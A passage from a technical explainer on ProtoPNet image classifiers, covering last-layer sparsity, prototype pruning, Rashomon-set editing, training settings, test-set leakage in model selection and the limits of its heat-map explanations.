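where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from prototype j to class k, $P_k$ is the set of prototypes assigned to class k, and λ is a positive constant. The second term is an L1 penalty, which means that it adds up absolute values. It covers only the other-class weights, and the aim is to bring these close to 0.

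### Less reasoning by exclusion

When a class has negative weights on other classes' prototypes, the network can classify a photograph as a clay-colored sparrow partly because it doesn't look like a Brewer's sparrow. Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on this kind of reasoning and more on what the bird does look like.

At the start of stage three, other species' prototypes can lower a species' logit by more than its own prototypes can raise it. If the 1,990 prototypes of other species each scored only 0.1, they would lower the logit by 99.5. The species' own ten prototypes would add only 92.1 if they all matched perfectly (with ε = 0.0001).

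The earlier example with two sparrows shows what changes. The clay-colored sparrow's prototypes A and B had similarity scores of 4.61 and 2.60, and the Brewer's sparrow's prototypes C and D had 3.93 and 1.42. Suppose stage three raises the own-class weights from 1 to 1.48 and the other-class weights from −0.5 to −0.02 (some totals are off by 0.01 because of rounding):

| | Weights 1 and −0.5 | Weights 1.48 and −0.02 |
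|---|---|---|
| A and B, contribution to clay-colored sparrow | +7.21 | +10.67 |
| C and D, contribution to clay-colored sparrow | −2.67 | −0.11 |
| Logit, clay-colored sparrow | 4.53 | 10.56 |
| Logit, Brewer's sparrow | 1.74 | 7.76 |
| Probability of clay-colored sparrow | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Almost all of the clay-colored sparrow's logit now comes from matches with its own prototypes. Its probability is the same because every weight rose by 0.48 and, as in stage one, a uniform shift doesn't affect the softmax probabilities.

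The uniform −0.5 therefore doesn't indicate which species resemble each other. A weight to a wrong species matters only if it differs from the weights to the other wrong species. For example, if C had a weight of −0.5 to the clay-colored sparrow and 0 to all other wrong species, a Brewer's sparrow head would lower only the clay-colored sparrow's score. Training keeps such a weight only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty.

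### Why the problem is convex

Stages one and two fixed every similarity score, so each logit is a weighted sum of known numbers. The cross-entropy is convex in the logits, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is also convex in the weights, because the logits depend on them linearly. The absolute values in the sparsity penalty are convex too, so the sum of the cross-entropy and the penalty is convex.

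Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor solution. Stage one has no such guarantee, because the backbone's weights affect the loss through many layers.

Although the problem is convex, it may have no best set of weights. If the own-class weights alone classify every training image correctly, each doubling of them lowers the cross-entropy without raising the penalty. The weights then depend partly on when training stops.

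### Near zero, but rarely at zero

An L1 penalty can make a weight exactly 0 at the minimum, whereas a penalty on squared weights usually only shrinks it. Suppose that, for a single weight $w$, the rest of the loss is $\tfrac12(w+0.3)^2$, which is lowest at −0.3. Adding $0.4\,|w|$ moves the minimum to exactly 0, while adding $0.4\,w^2$ moves it only to −0.17, and doubling the squared penalty moves it to −0.12. This happens because the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks as the weight approaches 0, but the gradient of an L1 penalty has the same magnitude at every nonzero weight. A weight therefore stays at 0 unless the gradient of the cross-entropy there is larger in magnitude than the L1 coefficient λ.

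Ordinary gradient descent tends to step over zero. If each step moves a weight by 0.001, a weight of −0.0004 goes to 0.0006 and then back to −0.0004. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their goal as weights of approximately 0, and counting the zeros requires a threshold. Schlinge and colleagues treat any weight between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero.

They had to start the other-class weights at 0 to get a sparse layer. In a convex problem, starting at −0.5 should lead to an equally low loss if training runs long enough, so their training was probably too short or its steps too small. With the Adam optimiser, a step is usually about as large as the learning rate. At the rate of 0.0001 that Wang and colleagues use for this layer, a weight needs about 5,000 steps to get from −0.5 to 0.

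In Schlinge and colleagues' bird networks, 99.3% of the last-layer weights ended up at zero, close to the 99.5% that would be zero if only the own-class weights were non-zero. About 2,800 weights are non-zero, and roughly 560 of those are negative. This result is less impressive because the penalty only had to keep most weights at their starting values.

The same procedure gave a much less sparse layer on a dataset with ten kinds of animals and five prototypes for each. Only 60% of the weights were zero, out of a possible 90%, so about a third of the other-class weights were nonzero. Readers of those networks' explanations would have to consider evidence against a class as well as evidence for it.

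### Pruning prototypes with mixed neighbours

Sparsity removes connections but leaves all 2,000 prototypes in place, including those that show sky or branches. Chen and colleagues remove such background prototypes by pruning those whose nearest training patches come from several classes.

Chen and colleagues' code prunes prototypes only after projecting them. For each prototype, it finds the six nearest patches in the training photographs and removes the prototype if fewer than three of them come from its class. One of the six is normally the patch that projection copied, so a prototype needs at least two more neighbours from its class to be kept. By default, the code then refits the last layer for 100 iterations.

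Suppose the six patches nearest to a clay-colored sparrow prototype come from three clay-colored sparrows, two Brewer's sparrows and a chipping sparrow. Pruning keeps this prototype. It removes a prototype of the same class that shows a patch of sky if the nearest patches come from two clay-colored sparrows, two gulls, a tern and an albatross. Because the rule tests only whether a prototype is typical of one class, it would also remove a plain brown wing that several sparrow species share, even though the wing is part of a bird.

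In 2023, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of pruning on cropped bird photographs with a VGG-19 backbone. They pruned an ordinary ProtoPNet and two versions with an added loss term, one for trivial prototypes (far from the class boundary) and one for support prototypes (near it):

| Network | Prototypes removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 666 | 78.2% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
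| Trivial prototypes | 701 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Support prototypes | 409 | 79.7% | 74.7% | 79.4% |

Pruning removed a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes, and accuracy after refitting was 0.2 points lower. Chen and colleagues' own results with this backbone had a standard deviation of 0.2 points between training runs, so the drop is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

The larger drop before refitting could come from an imbalance between species rather than from losing information the network needed. If a species' ten prototypes each contribute 2 to its logit and six are removed, its logit falls from 20 to 8, while the logit of a species with all ten stays at 20. Refitting can correct this by raising the weights of the remaining four prototypes.

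Refitting the last layer alone also seems sufficient. Rymarczyk and colleagues, whose network merges similar prototypes instead of deleting them, got higher accuracy by refitting only the last layer than by also retraining the prototypes or by retraining the whole network.

It is less certain that pruning removes the right prototypes. In Schlinge and colleagues' bird networks, the rule removed only about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They conclude that prototypes without a clear class still matter for classification, but the drop is smaller than the standard deviation across their four runs. More worryingly, the remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before, which suggests that pruning missed many background prototypes. The last layer also became slightly less sparse. The average number of non-zero weights connecting prototypes to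 other classes rose from about 800 to about 1,500, although this varied widely between runs.

### Many last layers that are almost equally good

Pruning applies the same rule to every prototype. A user may instead want to remove a particular prototype, such as one that shows a ruler beside a skin lesion, and find out immediately whether the network stays accurate without it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this without retraining.

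Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is below a chosen limit. Nobody can compute this set for an entire ProtoPNet because the backbone is too complicated. With a fixed backbone and fixed prototypes, only the last layer varies, and its loss is convex. Donnelly and colleagues describe the resulting set as follows:

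1. They train a ProtoPNet in the usual way and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. They set all other-class weights to exactly 0, so that each prototype has a single weight, to its own class.
3. They find the weights $\mathbf{w}^*$ with the lowest loss $L^*$. The loss is the cross-entropy plus a small penalty on the size of the weights, which keeps them from growing without limit.
4. They compute the Hessian $H$, a table of second derivatives that describes how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from $\mathbf{w}^*$ in any direction.
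5. They set a limit $L_{\max}$, usually 1.1 times $L^*$, and accept all weights $\mathbf{w}$ for which

$$(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)^{T}H\,(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)\le 2\,(L_{\max}-L^*)$$

The formula comes from approximating the loss near its minimum by a quadratic function. The slope is zero at the minimum, so only the second derivatives matter. The accepted weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension per prototype, centred on $\mathbf{w}^*$.

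For the bird network, the second step reduces the number of weights the Hessian covers from 400,000 to 2,000, which shrinks it from 160 billion entries (0.64 terabytes) to four million (16 megabytes). The paper's memory figures are eight times larger, apparently because bits were counted as bytes. Donnelly and colleagues also show how to sample last layers with other-class weights without storing the full Hessian.

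#### Removing and requiring prototypes

To remove a prototype, the program sets its weight to 0 and looks for accepted values of the other weights. Setting the weight to 0 cuts the ellipsoid with a flat surface. The cross-section is also an ellipsoid, so the user can remove another prototype in the same way.

Consider two prototypes of one class with best weights of 1.0 and 0.8. Let $L^*$ be 0.50 and the limit 0.55, so the left side of the inequality may be at most 0.10. If the weights change by $a$ and $b$, and the Hessian has 0.20 on its diagonal and 0.16 elsewhere, the left side is

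$$0.20\,a^2+0.32\,ab+0.20\,b^2$$

Removing the second prototype sets $b=-0.8$. If the first weight stays at 1.0, the result is 0.128, which exceeds the limit. But raising the first weight by 0.64, to 1.64, lowers the result to 0.046, and the loss is then about 0.523. The first prototype can replace the second because the two tend to score high on the same images, which is why the off-diagonal entry is large. If that entry were 0, no change to the first weight would help, and the program would report that the second prototype can't be removed.

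Donnelly and colleagues saw the same kind of compensation in their networks. When they removed one prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

The user can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight. The accepted weights then no longer form an ellipsoid, so the program handles removals first. It then solves another convex problem to find the lowest-loss weights that meet all the requirements. If their loss exceeds the limit, no last layer in the approximated set meets them all.

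#### Speed and accuracy

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on images of birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each. Computing the set took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes from each network, one at a time. Each removal took at most a few seconds, and test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

Deleting the prototypes and refitting all remaining weights also preserved accuracy, so the new method's advantage over a plain refit is mainly speed. Retraining the last layer with an L1 penalty on the weights of the unwanted prototypes did not bring all of those weights to 0, so unwanted prototypes still influenced predictions.

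In a user study, they placed a coloured square on every training photograph of the first 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They chose a network that had learned to rely on the squares, and asked people recruited online to remove the prototypes that showed them. Thirty-one participants removed 81 prototypes on average. The table compares the new method with three others, each applied to the same removals:

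| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rashomon set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| Set weights to 0 and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| Set weights to 0 only | almost none | −6.4 points |
| ProtoPDebug (retrains the network) | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |

ProtoPDebug's results had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so some users would have ended up with a much worse network than the average suggests. The time comparison favours the other methods, because each of them processed all of a user's removals in one pass, while the Rashomon set was updated after every change. Donnelly and colleagues rejected another 20 participants who found too few of the squares or removed too many unrelated prototypes, so the study shows what fairly careful users can achieve, and how many others would struggle.

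Removing a prototype also leaves the backbone unchanged. A latent patch near a coloured square may still encode the square's colour, and other prototypes can respond to that colour. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the broader criticism that varying only the linear layer explores a small part of the possible models and reveals little about other ways to reason from the same data.

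#### A prototype that could not go

Donnelly and colleagues also applied their method to a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Ten of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine of these ten, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program reported that removing the tenth as well would push the loss above the limit. When they removed all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

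The warning was correct about accuracy, but that doesn't make the tenth prototype medically sound. The limit depends only on the training loss, so it also protects a prototype that relies on a misleading pattern if the network needs that pattern to classify the training images.

Having more prototypes to choose from solved the problem in this case. Donnelly and colleagues added 25 randomly chosen latent patches from the training images as new prototypes and recomputed the set. They then removed all ten original targets, along with nine new prototypes that mostly showed background. The resulting network had 27 prototypes and the same 70.4% accuracy as the original.

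## The full training schedule and its settings

ProtoPNet's three training stages form a cycle that repeats several times after a short warm-up. Chen and colleagues set out the procedure in a chart for the reviewers of their paper. Together with the paper and later descriptions of the code, the chart gives the following algorithm, in which an epoch is one pass through the training images:

1. Load ImageNet weights into the backbone and give the two added layers random weights.
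2. Draw every number in every prototype uniformly at random between 0 and 1.
3. Set the last layer's weights to 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class.
4. Warm up by training only the added layers and the prototypes, for about five epochs.
5. Train the backbone, the added layers and the prototypes jointly for ten epochs, with the last layer fixed (stage one).
6. Project every prototype onto the nearest latent patch of its class (stage two).
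7. Fit the last layer for 20 epochs, with everything else fixed (stage three).
8. Go back to step 5, or stop here if the network meets the stopping rule described below.

The warm-up length comes from Wang and colleagues, whose own network starts with the same warm-up. Carmichael and colleagues count five rounds of last-layer fitting in the original code, or 100 epochs in total. If ten joint epochs precede each round, the network trains jointly for only 50 epochs. The last-layer epochs take less computation than the joint ones, though, because they need no gradients for the backbone.

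The chart differs from the paper in step 3, where it starts the other-class weights at 0. This should matter little in joint training, as explained under stage one. It matters more in step 7, because with those weights at 0 the last layer is already sparse before any fitting.

Steps 1 to 4 happen only once. From the second cycle on, joint training uses the last-layer weights fitted in step 7. A prototype with a small weight to its own class then has little influence on the cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy hardly moves it. The cluster and separation costs don't depend on these weights, so they apply to it as they do to any other prototype.

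### Why the backbone waits

The warm-up keeps the backbone fixed while the prototypes move towards the data. The prototypes start at random points and match almost nothing, but the backbone already has useful filters from ImageNet. If it trained from the first step, it would adapt to the random prototypes and could lose some of what it had learned.

The learning rate is 0.0001 for the backbone and 0.003 for the added layers and the prototypes. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) uses the same values for a later network. At these rates, with the Adam optimiser, a number in a prototype can move from 0 to 1 in about 330 steps, while a backbone weight moves by at most about 0.03 in that time.

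### An epoch of 240,000 images

Projections are ten epochs apart, or about 30,000 gradient steps. Epochs are long because Chen and colleagues' code augments the photographs offline, creating the rotated, skewed and mirrored copies once and saving them as files before training. Each epoch covers all of these copies, about 240,000 images, and takes 3,000 steps with batches of 80. Carmichael and colleagues count 30 copies per photograph, which would make about 180,000 images and 2,250 steps per epoch.

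Many later networks augment online, making a fresh random change each time they load a photograph. An epoch then covers only the 5,994 original training photographs and takes 75 steps, so epoch counts are not comparable with those of the original schedule, which uses saved copies. A last-layer weight needs about 5,000 steps to get from −0.5 to 0. The original schedule allows 60,000 steps in its 20 last-layer epochs, but 20 epochs with online augmentation allow only 1,500, which would move the weight to −0.35. If Schlinge and colleagues trained with short epochs, this could be why they could not get a sparse last layer from a start of −0.5.

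Moffett and colleagues used online augmentation to prevent overfitting, which also made their epochs much shorter than ProtoPNet's. In the *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, they write that the long schedule probably helped ProtoPNet reach reasonable accuracy with Euclidean distance, but that tuning many settings is slow when each training run takes a day or longer.

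Projection happens at long intervals. Doing it at every iteration would add a lot of computation, because each projection encodes about 6,000 photographs, 75 times as many as a training batch. It would also usually undo the preceding gradient step. A single step moves a prototype of depth 128 by roughly 0.03, which is seldom enough to make a different patch the nearest one, so projection would return the prototype to the patch it had just left. Over a longer interval, a prototype can move far enough to be projected onto a better patch.

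### When to stop

Chen and colleagues' stopping rule requires the cluster distance to fall below the separation distance, or Clst < −Sep in the notation used for stage one. The four-cell sparrow in the earlier example would meet this rule, with a cluster distance of 0.01 and a separation distance of 0.02.

This is hard because only ten of the 2,000 prototypes belong to the same class as a given bird photograph. If the prototypes were unrelated to their classes, the one closest to the photograph would belong to a wrong class 99.5% of the time.

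However, an average can hide failures. Suppose three images lie 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10 from the nearest prototype of their own class, and all three lie 0.05 from the nearest prototype of another class. The averages are 0.04 and 0.05, so the network passes, although the third image is closer to a wrong prototype. The rule also doesn't measure accuracy directly. It checks that the feature space has the intended structure, but a network could have this structure on its training images and still misclassify new ones.

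### The settings and what they do

| Setting | Value for the birds | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster cost weight, $\lambda_1$ | about 0.8 | Pulls patches towards prototypes of their own class |
| Separation cost weight, $\lambda_2$ | about 0.08 | Pushes patches away from other classes' prototypes |
| Sparsity weight, λ | about 0.0001 | Shrinks other-class weights in the last layer |
| Learning rate, backbone and last layer | 0.0001 | Changes these weights slowly |
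| Learning rate, added layers and prototypes | 0.003 | Lets the parts that start at random catch up |
| Depth, D | 128, 256 or 512 | Sets how many numbers describe a patch |
| Prototype size | 1 × 1 × D | Makes each prototype match a single cell |
| Prototypes per class | 10 | Limits how many parts can represent a species |
| Recommended hardware | 4 Tesla P-100 or 8 Tesla K-80 graphics processors | |

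Each of the three loss weights is the centre of the range that Moffett and colleagues searched when they tuned ProtoPNet. They varied the sparsity weight from 0.00001 to 0.001, and its centre is on a logarithmic scale. They complain that the literature poorly documents how such settings are chosen, even though the settings control the balance between accuracy and interpretability.

The cluster cost has ten times the weight of the separation cost, which keeps $\lambda_1$ well above $\lambda_2$, as the stage-one loss requires. Moffett and colleagues kept the same ratio in a second search, centred on 1.0 and 0.1, but they sampled from wide ranges. In their first search, about a fifth of the possible separation weights were negative, which would pull patches towards the wrong prototypes.

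The sparsity penalty has a coefficient of only 0.0001, but it applies to 398,000 weights. If they all start at −0.5, the penalty is 19.9, while a network that gives all 200 species the same probability has a cross-entropy of 5.3. The penalty therefore dominates the loss at the beginning of stage three, and most of the early decrease in the loss comes from shrinking the other-class weights.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* used a depth of 128 when it retrained ProtoPNet with the original code. Moffett and colleagues let the depth vary from a sixteenth of the backbone's output depth to twice that depth, and the number of added layers from zero to two. They found that ProtoPNet needed the added layers with Euclidean distance but did equally well without them with cosine similarity.

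### Why ten prototypes per class?

All three NeurIPS reviewers of Chen and colleagues' paper asked about the number of prototypes per class. One doubted that people use as many as ten regions to identify a bird. Chen and colleagues replied that a model with a VGG-16 backbone reached 72.4% accuracy with five prototypes per class, 76.1% with ten and 76.2% with fifteen.

Going from five to ten prototypes per species raises accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Going from ten to fifteen adds 1,000 prototypes to the network but raises accuracy by only 0.1 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.2 points between training runs with this backbone. Ten is therefore a sensible choice for this network on this dataset. The test doesn't show that a species has ten useful parts, because several of its prototypes may stand for the same part or for the background. Extra prototypes may help just by giving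 training more random starting points, which makes it more likely that some will settle on something useful.

The best number of prototypes probably depends on the loss and the data. Jia and colleagues' network needs only three active prototypes for most bird photographs, and Peng and colleagues' ProtoPNet did better on cars with one prototype per class than with ten.

#### The reviewers' other questions

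The second reviewer asked how the prototypes are initialised, how Chen and colleagues chose the prototypes' size, and how much computation the search over all patches takes, and suggested summarising the algorithm. The prototypes are initialised with a uniform random draw, as shown in step 2 of the chart. The reviewer accepted Chen and colleagues' answer on time complexity and changed the score to 6. The first reviewer also raised the score and called the paper a clear accept.

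The third reviewer asked how much the Euclidean distance mattered and whether Chen and colleagues had tried any other measure. The published paper kept the squared Euclidean distance, but later researchers got better results with cosine similarity.

### Choosing a model on the test photographs

A test set is meant to measure how well a network handles photographs that played no part in building it. Researchers normally set aside a separate validation set to compare settings and choose which version of the network to keep, then use the test set once, at the end. The bird dataset comes with 5,994 training photographs and 5,794 test photographs but no validation set, so researchers have to take one from the training photographs.

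Carmichael and colleagues found that the original ProtoPNet code uses the same images to select the best model and to evaluate it, as does the code for every derived image classifier they examined. Some of those projects inherited the problem by building on the original code. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that applies ProtoPNet to breast masses in X-ray images, found the same problem in the original work.

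In the code that Carmichael and colleagues reproduce, the program measures accuracy on the test photographs after a projection and writes the result into the name of the saved file. It also logs a message if the accuracy is above 70%. Carmichael and colleagues add that test accuracy influenced when training stopped. The reproduced lines show no automatic stop, but they make it easy for a person to keep the file with the highest test accuracy.

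#### How large the effect may be

Picking the highest score favours luck as well as quality. For a network that is right about 80% of the time, accuracy measured on 5,794 test photographs varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good models with independent errors will, on average, score about 0.8 points above their true accuracy. Models saved during one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the effect should be smaller for them. Using the test photographs to choose settings as well would make it larger.

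Moffett and colleagues' results allow a more direct estimate, because for each tuned network they report both the model that did best on validation images and the one that did best on test images. Across twelve comparisons, covering dogs and cars with three backbones and two similarity measures, choosing on the test images raised the reported accuracy by 0 to 2.5 points, with an average of about 0.9. Chen and colleagues probably gained less, because Moffett and colleagues were choosing among many runs with different settings.

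A bias of this size would barely affect a general assessment of ProtoPNet's accuracy, but it matters when researchers report that a later network beats an earlier one by half a point, especially if one team tried more settings than the other. Comparisons within a paper are safer if the researchers chose every network in the same way.

The same problem affects the comparison of five, ten and fifteen prototypes. The 76.1% accuracy with ten is identical to the published test accuracy for VGG-16, so Chen and colleagues apparently ran this comparison on the test photographs too. If so, they used the same photographs to justify a setting and to measure the final accuracy. The drop in accuracy at five prototypes is still far too large to be explained by choosing the setting on the test photographs.

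Carmichael and colleagues fixed the problem in their own network by setting aside 10% of the training photographs for validation. This leaves about 27 photographs per species for training instead of 30. With about 600 validation photographs, the accuracy estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the procedure may not pick the best model. The test score is still a fair estimate of the chosen model's accuracy.

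#### Attempts to reproduce the results

Carmichael and colleagues also report that, using the original code and instructions, they came close to the published accuracies but could not match them, and they cite others who had the same trouble. Selecting models on the test photographs could explain part of such a gap, as could differences in settings or in when training stopped.

Others have also tried to reproduce the published accuracies. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* reports 78.3% with a DenseNet-121 backbone and the original code, below the published 80.2%. Wang and colleagues' ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone reached 78.2% before pruning, slightly above the published 78.0%.

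## How a prediction is read, and what the explanation leaves out

A trained ProtoPNet's prediction comes with a scoring sheet for every species. Chen and colleagues print parts of two such sheets for a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Each row shows the photograph with a box around the region that best matches one prototype, the prototype itself, the training photograph it came from, and the activation map. The row then multiplies the similarity score by the last-layer weight to give points for the species. These are the top three rows for the correct species and for the red-cockaded woodpecker, a rival:

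| Species | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Total, all rows** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
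| **Total, all rows** | | | **16.886** |

The similarity scores account for nearly all of the difference. If the red-bellied woodpecker's top three rows had the rival's weights, they would still add up to 15.7 points, down from 16.9. But these rows make up only about half of the species' total, and the rest comes from its other prototypes and from any prototypes of other classes whose weights training did not bring to zero.

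The sum is exact by construction, so anyone who has all the scores and weights can redo the calculation and get the same class. This is Chen and colleagues' main argument for building the explanation into the network. With an ordinary network, a researcher could find the image patches that most strongly activate a filter and call them prototypes, but the network would not use those prototypes to classify images, so they might not reflect its decisions.

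Carmichael and colleagues count 4,000 numbers in the complete explanation for one bird species, a score and a weight for each of the 2,000 prototypes. Looking only at the species' own ten prototypes reduces this to 20. Their own network, PixPNet, leaves only ten numbers because it adds up a class's prototype scores without weights to get the logit.

The arithmetic does not guarantee two further things a reader is likely to conclude from the sheet: that the pixels in the box produced the score, and that the two patches are similar for the reason a person would give when looking at them.

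### How the boxes are drawn

To draw a prototype, the program does the following:

1. It runs the training photograph that supplied the prototype through the network and takes the prototype's 7 × 7 activation map.
2. It enlarges the map to 224 × 224 with bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the 49 original ones.
3. It finds the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, the value that 95% of the pixels fall below.
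4. It cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above this value.

The box on a new photograph marks the highly activated region in the same way. The top 5% of the map is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 × 50 square, which is larger than the 32 × 32 pixels that line up with one latent patch.

The threshold is relative, so every photograph gets a box for every prototype, even if the part is missing. Only the score shows whether the match is good. The box can also cover much more than 5% of the picture. If two cells in opposite corners both have high similarities, a box that contains both will cover nearly all of it.

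Chen and colleagues checked what the boxes contain by finding the prototypes nearest to a photograph and the image patches nearest to a prototype. The three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay all showed wings of that species, and each matched the bird's wing. For a cardinal, all three showed heads and matched the bird's head. For the second check, they took three prototypes and searched all the training and test photographs for the nearest patches. One prototype's nearest patches all showed heads of black-footed albatrosses, another's showed yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and the third's showed gulls' feet.

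*This Looks Like That* reports that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same thing and mostly come from its own class, except for the background prototypes that pruning targets. This is good evidence that the feature space groups recognisable parts, but it rests on the researchers' own inspection and a few printed examples. The jay example also shows the redundancy described under stage one, since its three best matches are all on the wing.

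### Does the score depend on the pixels in the box?

The receptive field of a number in a network is the set of input pixels that can affect it. After one layer of 3 × 3 filters, each number depends on a 3 × 3 block of pixels. After a second such layer, each number depends on a 5 × 5 block, because it uses nine numbers from the first layer, each with its own overlapping 3 × 3 block. Layers that shrink the grid speed up this growth, since one step on a coarser grid spans more pixels.

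Carmichael and colleagues found that in most of the backbones used with ProtoPNet and its successors, the average receptive field of a latent patch is 100% of the image. Among the backbones Chen and colleagues tested, VGG-19 has the smallest, at about 70%. A box around a bird's head therefore marks the position of a cell in the grid, but the cell's vector may also depend on the tail, the branch and the sky.

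They also object to enlarging the feature map, which assumes that each cell's position in the map corresponds to the same position in the photograph. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its feature map, ProtoPNet's scores would not change, because max pooling ignores position, but every heat map would be flipped across the diagonal. Ordinary convolutional backbones don't do this, so the example shows only that the scores alone don't guarantee that a heat map marks the right place. Schlinge and colleagues also saw this assumption as a key disadvantage of enlarging the map.

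A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a prototype's similarity score, but not how much each one does. Carmichael and colleagues measured this influence with a relevance ordering test. They started with an image of random pixels and restored the real ones, beginning with those the heat map ranked highest, until the similarity score returned to its original value. If the heat map is good, this should take few pixels.

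Their remedy has two parts. To draw the heat map, a program computes the exact receptive field of each cell and assigns the cell's similarity to every pixel in it, keeping the highest value where fields overlap. They also cut the backbone off at an earlier layer, so that each latent patch depends on less of the image. The table shows some of the resulting networks, tested on uncropped bird photographs:

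| Backbone, cut off after | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, enlarged map | Pixels needed, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50, third block | 69.8% | 76.6% | 97.8% | 72.8% |

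Recovering the score takes fewer pixels with the new map in every case. With the enlarged map, all ten networks tested needed at least 30% of the pixels, far more than the 5% that define the box. Averaged over the course of the test, the VGG-19 network still regained 85% of the lost score with the enlarged map, against 92% with the new map. Much of the score evidently returns early, and the last part depends on pixels that the enlarged map ranks low.

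Shrinking the receptive field enough to match parts of a bird lowers accuracy. Accuracy was 81.8% with a receptive field of 100%, and more than six points lower with a field of about a tenth of the image. In the more accurate versions in the table, each patch depends on half the photograph or more. Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet is the only network of this kind that truly localizes to object parts, but this is hard to accept for a patch that covers 70% of the picture.

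Schlinge and colleagues used Prototypical Relevance Propagation instead, which traces a similarity score back through the layers to the pixels. In Carmichael and colleagues' test, it did better than the enlarged map on ResNet-18, needing 25.4% of the pixels compared with 96.8% for the map, but on ResNet-50 it needed all of them.

Changes to training can also reduce the problem. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) tests a network by modifying an image and comparing the similarity maps before and after. Adding a loss term for spatial alignment made ProtoPNet's maps more consistent, and masking parts of the training images as well made them more consistent still.

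*ProtoQuant* (2026) still calls this instability one of the most critical limitations of prototypical-part networks. Its benchmark results complicate the argument from receptive fields, because they show that a patch can use the whole image and still have a stable score. The change in prototype activation was 0.07 with a transformer backbone, in which every patch can draw directly on every other, and 6.80 with a convolutional one.

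Chen and colleagues defend the boxes by comparing ProtoPNet with other models that highlight regions. Some of those models need people to label the parts in the training images, and others use a second neural network to decide where to look, without explaining its choice. ProtoPNet needs no part labels, and it highlights a region because the latent patch there is close to a particular prototype. That reason holds even if the box is drawn badly. Carmichael and colleagues accept this point and favour built-in explanations over post hoc ones, but they object that the boxes and heat maps are not part of the calculation and rest on assumptions that nobody had tested.

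### Why do two patches count as similar?

A high similarity score means that two vectors are close together, but it doesn't show whether the patches share a colour, a shape or a texture. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models, lists this among the open problems. It reproduces an example from ProtoTree, a related network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. In the example, pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person have similarities of 0.960 to 0.993.

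Nauta, Jutte and colleagues developed a way to find out what a prototype depends on in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They altered one visual property of a photograph at a time and measured how far the similarity score fell:

- **Hue:** they shifted the colours.
- **Saturation:** they averaged the image with a greyscale copy.
- **Contrast:** they averaged it with a uniform grey.
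- **Shape:** they displaced the pixels along a wave, horizontally and vertically.
- **Texture:** they applied a noise filter that smooths fine detail but keeps the outline.

A stronger alteration would usually cause a larger fall, so they adjusted the five alterations until each moved the training images by the same average distance in the feature map, 0.0002. They also compared the prototype with the same patch before and after each alteration.

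For a single photograph, the importance of a property is simply the fall in the score. For a prototype in general, they average this over all training images, with the original scores as weights:

$$\text{importance}_j=\frac{\sum_k g_{jk}\,(g_{jk}-\hat g_{jk})}{\sum_k g_{jk}}$$

Here $g_{jk}$ is the score of prototype j on image k, and $\hat g_{jk}$ is the score after the alteration. The weights reduce the influence of images that lack the part. Suppose three images have scores of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.1, and a change of hue lowers them by 1.2, 0.4 and 0. The plain average of the drops is 0.53, and the weighted average is 0.92.

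In one ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, saturation and contrast had a small influence on matches, which varied little between prototypes. The influence of shape, texture and especially hue varied much more, so each mattered a great deal for some prototypes and hardly at all for others. A reader therefore can't assume that one property, such as shape, explains every match.

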